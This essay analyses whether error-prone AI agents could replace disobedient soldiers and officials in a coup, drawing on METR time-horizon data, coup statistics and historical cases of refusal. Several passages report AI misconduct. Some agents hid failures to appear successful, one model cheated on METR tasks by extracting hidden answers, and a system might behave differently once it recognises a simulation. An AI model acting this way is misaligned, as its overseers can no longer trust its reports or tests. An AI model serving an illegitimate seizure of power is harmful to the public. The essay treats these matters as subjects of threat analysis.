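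This improvement depends heavily on noticing the failures. If half of them go unnoticed, the plan succeeds only 59 percent of the time. An agent that prioritizes appearing to succeed over succeeding, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, would make this worse by trying to hide the failures that most needed a second attempt. The second attempt also has to avoid repeating the first one's mistake. If the same misunderstanding makes the second attempt fail half the time, the plan's chance of success is about 60 percent even when someone notices every failure.

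Some steps may not allow a second attempt because they depend on secrecy or can't be undone. An officer asked to join the plot may report it to his superiors, and firing on a crowd is irreversible. If four of the twenty steps are like this and the other sixteen allow one retry, the plan succeeds about 78 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, the AI would have to complete each of those four steps 99.7 percent of the time, while 95 percent would still be enough for the rest.

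An executive coup usually leaves more room for retries than a military coup, in which officers may have only one night to succeed. If a court blocks a decree, the leader can rewrite it or wait for a judge to retire. Davidson told AXRP that opponents of Venezuela's leader had him jailed for a time, but he returned to power and became an autocrat. But a leader can lose this advantage if an early failure reveals his plans to his opponents.

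### What a ruler could leave to unreliable machines

For a ruler already in office, surveillance, mass propaganda and most routine administration fit the modest view. The work comes in small pieces, a mistake usually does the ruler little harm, and he can run the system again. Spying on opponents' computers often fits too. AI can also replace large numbers of people in these jobs, so a system that makes many mistakes might still save him much labour.

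Overall planning fits the demanding view best, because a bad plan can spoil work that everyone else does well, and the ruler may not recognise it in time. A single coordinated cyberattack on an army and the secret recruitment of officers also require very high reliability. Armed enforcement is harder to classify. An order to guard a building is short and specific, so task obedience may be enough, but the machines must obey almost perfectly when a mistake could defeat the power grab. Davidson and colleagues warn that one bad response from a military AI could be catastrophic, so they think reviewing its records afterwards would not be an adequate safeguard. Such a review would also be of little use to a ruler whose coup had already failed.

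The tasks that tolerate more error might be enough for a head of state whose police and soldiers already obey him. Davidson and colleagues describe an executive coup without robot soldiers, in which a leader uses AI to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents until he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful resistance. But that plan also includes political strategy and the disguised cyberattack, which tolerate much less error. He might leave those to human advisers or do without the attack, but he would still need someone to keep the legislators out if they came back.

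In Xinjiang, the computers supplied names to a state that already had police to make the arrests and guards to run the camps. The head of an AI company who had only the names could not arrest anyone.

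## How often AI agents complete the tasks they are given

A would-be ruler who wants to hand work to AI agents needs to know how often they finish it. The best-known figures come from METR, which measures how long a task the agents can complete, mostly in software.

### Timing people, then testing machines

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve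 and is always shorter.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent may finish them sooner. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

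Much of the work of a police state consists of short, separate tasks. Transcribing a million phone calls takes years of labour, but the agent only needs to be able to handle one call at a time. A campaign to dissolve a legislature is a long task in METR's sense, because each step depends on how the earlier ones turned out.

METR times people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. An official who has run the same office for ten years would usually be faster, so a task METR rates at two hours may take that official much less time.

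### From five minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives horizons on this set for some leading models released since 2024. The values for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
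|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
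| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first four rows date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to about 294, and that of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. These four values may also be slightly too high, but an error of that size would be small compared with the intervals.

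The intervals are widest for the newest models because METR is running out of tasks that these models fail. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which left little evidence of where its limit was. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026), quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the other lengths are estimates. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

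Cheating has also made newer models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A ruler who judged an agent by its reported successes would also have trouble telling how much it could do.

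An independent check suggests that the growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in people's times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages their times, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

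### From half the time to nearly always

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar and does not address reliability. He points out that Mythos Preview would have plenty of room to improve on METR's existing tasks if the bar were 80 or 95 percent. A would-be ruler will often need even higher reliability, particularly for steps he cannot repeat.

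In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the failure rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50 percent horizon corresponds to the half-life. If *T*₅₀ is that horizon, the horizon at success rate *r* is

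*T*ᵣ = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*r*)/ln 2.

Under this model, the 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about 0.0145 times as long. If Mythos Preview has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, its predicted horizon is about 5.2 hours at 80 percent and about 14 minutes at 99 percent. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 percent. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours, which is still below the prediction. Earlier AI models also fall short of their predicted horizons.

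| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the prediction lies within the interval around the measured value, so neither result would mean much alone. But the measured value differs from the prediction in the same direction for all four models. If the true 50 percent horizon of Mythos Preview is longer than 16 hours, the gap between its horizon and the prediction is larger than the table shows.

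The gap implies that agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, probably because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an AI. Suppose a fifth of tasks at every length need some skill that an agent lacks. The agent could have a 50 percent horizon of several days, but its success rate would never exceed 80 percent at any length. A ruler could not make such an agent dependable just by splitting its work into shorter tasks.

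The figure of 14 minutes is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured a 99 percent horizon. METR says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the logarithm of task length. If such a curve passes through 50 percent at 16 hours and 80 percent at 3 hours 6 minutes, it reaches 99 percent at about 4 minutes instead of 14.

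Even the choice between 4 and 14 minutes may not mean much. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person takes. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, knowing how long a task takes a person does little to help predict whether an AI will get it right.

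### The same job, several times

An agent with a 50 percent success rate could have even odds on every task, or it could always succeed at half of them and always fail at the other half. METR's repeated runs suggest something in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

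This limits what a ruler can gain by ordering more attempts. Suppose the agent has an even chance of completing a task in the mixed third each time it tries. Five attempts at every task would raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to about 66 percent, compared with 97 percent if every attempt at every task were an independent coin toss. But the ruler could use trial jobs to find the third that the agent always completes, and give it only work of that kind. The agent might then be very dependable, as long as the real jobs resembled the trials.

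A newer result comes from OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in a test of financial and data analysis, the model got 62.5 percent of the questions right on all five independent attempts. The questions use real spreadsheets and reports. One requires the model to work out how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

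If the model were equally good at every question, getting 62.5 percent right five times in a row would require about 91 percent accuracy on each attempt. At the other extreme, it might always get the same 62.5 percent of questions right and the rest wrong. A ruler would much prefer the second kind of model if he could tell in advance which questions it would get right. If he couldn't, he would have to check every answer, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

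### Agents at work in AI companies

Real jobs are messier than METR's tests, and agents do worse at them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its staff's use of coding agents, estimates how long each job would have taken a person and how often agents finished without help. For jobs of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

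These figures also don't fit Ord's model. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a job squares the chance of success, so a 46 percent success rate on the shorter jobs should mean about 21 percent on the longer ones. The actual rate was 35 percent. Success also seems to depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing some of the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives further rates for August to October, including 69 percent for communication and 58 percent for analysis. It also notes that work which appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

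Naam used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate an 80 percent horizon for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that projections from METR's chart overstate the horizon at OpenAI by a factor of 33.

Part of that gap comes from measuring different things. METR's timed workers are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, so a job that counts as 16 minutes at OpenAI could count as more than two hours on METR's scale. The staff also chose which jobs to give the agents, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved. Still, these agents are among the most heavily used in the world, and their users know them well. A ministry that had just bought the same agents would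 probably have less success with them.

### From software to politics

METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so that a computer can score them. An order to secure a provincial governor's support has neither property. The governor may agree in public but do nothing, and advisers could disagree for months about whether the order had succeeded.

METR acknowledges in its original paper that few of the tasks penalize a single mistake and none involves other autonomous agents. Witkin quotes this list of differences from real work in *Against the METR graph*, where he argues more broadly that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. A power grab, unlike the repair of a faulty program, has opponents who are trying to make it fail. If an agent finds a weakness in a court's procedures, for example, the judges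 can change them the next day.

Witkin's conclusion is too strong for the more clerical parts of a power grab. Sorting files and searching accounts are quite like METR's tasks, so METR's results are some evidence of how well agents would do them, though much weaker evidence of how well agents would choose when to dismiss a general.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends outside software, including in self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though many of the comparisons relied on less robust data. Time horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so a figure for coups can't be inferred from that range.

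A closer comparison comes from the tasks METR added in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of these tasks call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

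The summary links this weakness to training. Developers can reward a model automatically when its code runs or its proof is correct, but they have no such signal for whether a research direction was wise, which often takes years to find out. The same is true of a political strategy. A developer could train an agent on thousands of simulated crises, but somebody would have to decide which responses worked.

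But political work is not always harder for AI than software work. Models have beaten champion debaters at changing strangers' opinions about policy, which no one could have predicted from their ability to debug software. Because skill at software transfers poorly to political work, a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that AI can run a power grab, and a short one is weak evidence that it can't help with part of one.

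### How long a shortfall might last

These figures may soon be out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. On the January 2026 task set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 89 days would mean growth of about 17 times a year.

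Fithian's finding casts some doubt on the fastest rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was mostly in the easier range. But the next year's growth was outside that range. The horizon rose from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 for Opus 4.6, and the rise would be fivefold even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

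AI agents have improved faster than some forecasters expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) discusses a prediction its author made early that year that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks of the prediction, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours in the spring.

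If the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview doubled every four months, it would grow from about 3 hours to a 40-hour working week in 15 months. If it doubled every seven months, this would take a little over two years. Reaching 40 hours from Naam's figure of 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI would take about two and a half years at the faster rate and more than four at the slower one. Naam argues that the real-work horizon has been growing much more slowly than METR's trend, in which case it would take even longer.

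Time horizons at higher success rates may not grow at the same pace either. METR expects them to, since its 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed similar trends. But between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The 80 percent horizon then more than doubled with Mythos Preview. The confidence intervals are so wide that neither change helps much in predicting the next one.

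AI agents' judgment is improving too, though from a low level. On the test-design tasks, METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

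Anthropic had not released the models behind that acceleration. A president who buys AI can judge it by published tests of public models, but the head of an AI company may already have a better model, and outsiders may not know how reliable it is.

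## How often soldiers and officials refuse orders

Time horizons compare AI agents with skilled people who are trying to complete a task, but a would-be ruler also has to compare them with soldiers and officials who may not want to do it. Nobody has measured how often soldiers and officials refuse orders in a power grab. The nearest substitutes are counts of coups and protest movements, and records of a few well-documented nights when the outcome depended on who obeyed.

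### Half of coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet plot, which removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded. Coups had become rarer since the 1960s, but 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded.

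By 2024 the two researchers had expanded the dataset to 491 attempts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses the dataset, counts 245 coups that removed a leader, so the success rate is still about 50 percent. On August 29, 2026, Powell provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise the data.

The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments have reasons to invent them. A rival dataset, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, includes conspiracies. From 1945 to early 2026 it lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them. Some of the conspiracies presumably collapsed because an officer whom the plotters needed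 refused to take part. Powell and Thyne's figures would omit such refusals, even though they were decisive.

They also exclude executive coups, and removed 52 from the earlier lists they used. Chin and Wright, two political scientists with their own dataset of coup types, wrote in Asia Times that more than four in five executive coups by democratically elected leaders succeed.

None of these figures is a refusal rate. Soldiers who stay in their barracks during a coup may be disobeying the plotters, the government or both. A coup can also succeed while most of the army stays passive.

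### When an army stops obeying

Mass protests test obedience more directly, because governments often order their forces to act against the protesters. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

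Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only when security forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale. They excluded individual deserters and civil servants who stopped cooperating. By this measure, defections occurred in about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones. Since 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, at least 28 percent of all nonviolent campaigns involved defections (0.53 × 0.52), and the share is higher if some failed campaigns also had them. But almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a mass defection. A ruler can lose his civilian supporters while his army holds together, as happened in several of the 1989 revolutions in Europe.

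They found that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when the security forces defected. This figure is a ratio of relative risks, so it multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the probability of success. If a campaign starts with odds of 1 to 4, a factor of 46 raises them to 11.5 to 1. Leaving partial successes aside, its chance of winning rises from 20 percent to 92 percent. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true factor could be much smaller. Among violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

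Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data may make nonviolence look too successful, since movements that a government crushed early often left little trace. They expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but did not find a significant increase. They also did not record whether soldiers defected before or after a campaign began to win, so they could not tell whether defections brought governments down or soldiers defected because the government was already falling. Singh's theory of coups suggests that both happen at once, because each unit acts on what it expects the others to do. If soldiers mostly abandon rulers who are already losing, machines that never defect would save fewer rulers than the factor of 46 implies.

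### Refusals that decided the outcome

In March 1920, a naval brigade that the German government had ordered to disband marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. Most senior army officers would not fire on fellow soldiers to protect the elected government, so it fled. But officials in the ministries would not take Kapp's orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and a general strike paralysed the city. He gave up after four days. He had enough soldiers, but failed because too few officials would work for him. A system that could run a payments office, even clumsily, might have helped him more than another brigade, provided that he controlled it rather than the bank.

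Refusal was less open in Leipzig, East Germany, on October 9, 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through the city, where thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting. Many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, which East German leaders had publicly defended. Some militiamen had stayed away. The crowd was much larger than local party officials and police commanders had planned for, so they told their forces to hold back unless attacked. Egon Krenz, who oversaw security for the party leadership in Berlin, approved this only after the march had passed. As far as historians can tell, nobody gave an order to shoot that evening, so the forces had no such order to refuse.

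The Soviet plotters of August 1991 wanted Alpha, a special unit of the KGB, to lead the assault on the Russian parliament building. Its officers judged that the attack would kill a great many people and refused to carry it out. Few other units had trained for such an operation, so Alpha's refusal hurt the plotters more than an ordinary battalion's would have. Yet in January of the same year, Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, which unarmed Lithuanians were defending, in an attack that killed more than a dozen people. Alpha's refusal rate across these two operations would be 50 percent, but that rate would have been almost no use to the plotters.

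### Obeying slowly in Seoul

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, classifies the episode as an executive coup and says elite units mobilised to occupy key institutions. According to *South Korea Dodges Coup Attempt*, the military's counterintelligence command had orders to detain leading politicians, including the Speaker and the head of Yoon's own party. Before it detained any of them, lawmakers got past the armed blockade and voted 190 to 0 against martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

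Most of the soldiers did not openly refuse. They went armed to the National Assembly, and some went inside, but they mostly avoided using force on the people in their way. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had told him by phone to drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not carry out the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the quick vote to lift martial law partly to citizens' resistance and partly to how passively soldiers and police had carried out their duties.

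In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges found that he had meant martial law to paralyse the National Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He appealed. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for failing to consult the Cabinet properly and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

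Yoon's guards had been much keener than the soldiers to carry out their orders. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reports that they put up barbed wire and practised forming human chains. In early January 2025 they turned investigators away from Yoon's residence, but when the investigators came back less than two weeks later with far more police, most of the guards stood aside.

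History may have influenced the soldiers. In May 1980, the South Korean army killed many people while crushing an uprising in Gwangju, and the country has spent decades coming to terms with it. Opposition leader Park Chan-dae told parliament that "May 1980 saved December 2024" (OPB, 2025). His claim is hard to test, but soldiers in Seoul had reason to think a court might one day examine what they did.

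### The general who refused in Beijing

On May 18, 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian left a Beijing hospital to receive an order for his 38th Group Army. It was to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by May 20 to enforce martial law against mass demonstrations. His account is in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his court-martial.

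Xu began with practical questions, such as what "other weapons" meant (heavy machine guns). He then told his superiors that this was a political movement and they should mainly use political means. If they had to use force, he said, the police ought to be enough, and if they insisted on using the field army, they could keep it in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that battle lines are clear in a war, but in Beijing soldiers would be mixed in with ordinary people, and good people with bad.

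His superiors told him to pass the order on anyway. He telephoned his army's political commissar, relayed it and said he would not command the operation himself. He told the court he had thought his army should carry out the order, but "as an individual, I was unwilling to participate".

The operation went ahead under other officers. On the night of June 3, troops, including soldiers from the 38th, shot their way into the city, killing at least several hundred people. Xu went to prison. At his trial, his lawyer had argued that declining to act was different from obstructing the troops. The prosecution emphasized the example he had set, reading out foreign news reports and leaflets that called him a hero of democracy.

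Xu took a great personal risk, but his superiors could replace him. They had more than two weeks before the shooting, and other officers were willing to take over. If a third of all commanders would refuse such an order, each deciding independently, the chance that a commander and the next two officers in line would all refuse is only 1 in 27. In Moscow in 1991, the officers influenced one another's decisions. They knew that colleagues in other units were hesitating too, and each refusal made the next one safer.

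### Orders that leaders never give

Calculating a refusal rate requires a count of the orders that people obeyed, which nobody keeps. Even with perfect records, an average would mislead, because the same people obey some orders and refuse others. The Soviet special forces unit Alpha attacked in Vilnius in January 1991 but refused to attack in Moscow that August. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol's guards blocked his arrest in January 2025 until they faced a much larger force. General Xu Qinxian, who refused to lead troops into Beijing against protesters in 1989, had served for almost 40 years and did not object to fighting a war.

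The record also leaves out orders that leaders never gave because they expected a refusal. Chin and Wright point out in Asia Times that a leader who attempts an executive coup presumably thinks he has a good chance of success. The high success rate of such coups is therefore partly a result of who attempts them, and it does not mean that four in five elected leaders could overthrow their constitutions if they tried. Chin and Wright find Yoon's case very unusual because he went ahead seemingly without the support of his own party's leaders.

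Suppose a leader wants to give 100 orders. His soldiers are 90 percent likely to refuse each of 50 orders and 5 percent likely to refuse each of the other 50. If he gave all 100, they would refuse about 48. But he can tell the two kinds apart nine times out of ten, and he gives only the orders he thinks they are unlikely to refuse. He gives 50 orders, 45 that they are unlikely to refuse and 5 that he misjudged, and the soldiers refuse about 7.

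The leader wanted 100 orders carried out, but these soldiers carried out only 43. A historian would find a refusal rate of 13.5 percent and might conclude that the soldiers were fairly obedient, because 50 of the other 57 orders would never have appeared in any record of disobedience. Machines that obeyed everything would carry out those 57 as well.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that states and economies serve human interests partly because they cannot function without human labour, and that people overlook this because "we have never seen its absence".

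### Clumsy machines that don't refuse

Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that unmanned vehicles will be "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors". They might not have to be very effective. Suppose a plan requires three ordinary duties and one order that most soldiers would refuse, and it fails if any part fails. Suppose also that soldiers perform each ordinary duty 95 percent of the time but obey the difficult order only 30 percent of the time, while machines succeed at each of the four tasks 80 percent of the time. The machines are four times as likely to fail at an ordinary duty, but they complete the whole plan 41 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the soldiers. If the would-be ruler can retry each failed ordinary duty once, the machines' chance rises to 71 percent and the soldiers' only to 30 percent.

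The result depends almost entirely on that 30 percent. If the soldiers obeyed the difficult order 90 percent of the time, they would complete the plan 77 percent of the time without second attempts, far more often than the machines. Unreliable machines are therefore most useful in countries where soldiers would probably refuse, such as established democracies.

The comparison also assumes that a machine's failures are ordinary mistakes. Supporters of the demanding view can reply that human refusals are usually visible and partial. Xu refused his superiors in person, and his army marched without him. The Soviet plotters learned before the assault began that they could not count on Alpha, so they could call it off. An AI system that was going to disobey, by contrast, might give no sign until the operation had begun, and all its copies might disobey at once.

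A would-be ruler can be better off with soldiers who might warn him before refusing than with more obedient machines that never do. Suppose victory is worth 1 to him, defeat 0, and calling off the attempt in time 0.5. His soldiers have a 50 percent chance of obeying and, if they are going to refuse, an 80 percent chance of warning him beforehand. Their expected value to him is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.7. Machines that obey 65 percent of the time and never give a warning are worth 0.65.

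But this assumes that a would-be ruler can safely call off the attempt, which may not be true once he has acted openly. Yoon backed down within hours and still received a life sentence. If calling off the attempt is worth only 0.1, the value of using soldiers falls to 0.54 and the machines are the better choice.

Human refusal can also be hard to see. From his office, Yoon could not easily have told soldiers who were deliberately moving slowly from soldiers who were delayed by the crowd. Partial refusal can spread, as the Soviet plotters found when doubts passed from one unit to the next.

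A would-be ruler can't safely ask a colonel in advance whether he would clear a parliament by force, because asking would reveal the plot. But the ruler could give an AI system that order a thousand times in simulation with few people knowing. If it obeyed every time, he could be 95 percent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such orders in simulation. He would learn little from this test if the system could recognise a simulation and behaved differently outside one.

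## How rulers governed through mercenaries and self-interested officials

Rulers who doubted that their own subjects would fight for them have often hired or bought foreign soldiers. Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine official, calls hired soldiers "useless and dangerous" in *The Prince* (c. 1513). He argues that an able mercenary captain will want power for himself and an inept one will lose the war.

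Machiavelli wanted rulers to arm their own citizens instead of hiring mercenaries. But the citizen militia he organised for Florence collapsed against Spanish troops at Prato in 1512, and the republic fell soon afterwards, so his alternative was not obviously safer. Rulers also had good reasons to hire soldiers, and many got years of useful service before the arrangement did them any harm.

### Armies that turned on their employers

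Carthage, a trading city with few citizens to spare, fought Rome over Sicily for 23 years, largely with hired troops. It lost in 241 BC and owed Rome a large indemnity, so it tried to bargain down the back pay of about 20,000 of its soldiers. According to the Greek historian Polybius, the commander in Sicily had sent the men back in small groups so that the city could pay off each group before the next arrived, but the government let them gather. They mutinied, many of Carthage's African subjects joined them, and Carthage took more than three years to defeat them. Rome used the opportunity to take Sardinia.

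Polybius adds that Carthage hired men from many peoples because soldiers without a common language would find it hard to conspire. This made plots slower to form, but once the men were angry, no general could address them all and calm them down.

Italian cities of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries hired condottieri, captains who brought their own companies under contract. This let a rich city fight without taking its craftsmen from their work or arming people who might rebel. Milan hired Francesco Sforza in 1447 to fight Venice. He won a major battle the following year, changed sides within weeks, starved Milan into surrender and became its duke in 1450.

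Machiavelli also discusses Sir John Hawkwood, an English captain who served Florence until he died in 1394 and never betrayed it. The city buried him with great honour, but Machiavelli argues that nobody can know whether he was loyal, because he never won a victory large enough to put Florence at his mercy. Similarly, a spotless record in small jobs would not show whether an AI system was loyal.

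The sultans of Egypt bought soldiers rather than hiring them. Dealers brought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and their owners converted them to Islam, trained them for years and then freed them to serve as elite cavalry, known as Mamluks. Far from their families, they depended on the man who had bought them. In 1239 most of Sultan al-Salih Ayyub's other troops deserted him, but his slave soldiers stayed, and he then bought many more. They served him well until he died in 1249, during a French invasion, and a few months later they helped destroy the invading army. But his son Turanshah began giving their posts to his own followers, so they killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

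Al-Salih got almost everything he had paid for from his soldiers, but their loyalty was to him personally and did not pass to his heir. Later Mamluk sultans regularly had the same problem with soldiers their predecessors had bought.

In Russia, the government used the Wagner Group, a private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, to fight in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries while denying any connection with it. Wagner also recruited tens of thousands of prisoners and readily accepted heavy losses among them to capture the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023. The following month, the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by July 1, but Prigozhin refused. On June 24, his men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost unopposed and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way. He called off the advance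 the same day, after Belarus's president brokered a deal. Two months later he died in a plane crash.

Using mercenaries gave President Vladimir Putin nearly a decade of deniable warfare, but it also led to a mutiny. He survived it, although much of his army stood aside that day while an armed column drove towards his capital.

These soldiers turned on their employers when they stood to lose their pay or position. Carthage no longer needed its army, Turanshah was replacing his father's men, and the Russian defence ministry wanted to absorb Wagner. Sforza had most to fear from a peace in which Milan no longer needed him. Servants of doubtful loyalty may still serve well while the arrangement suits them, so a ruler may see little sign of trouble until he tries to end it.

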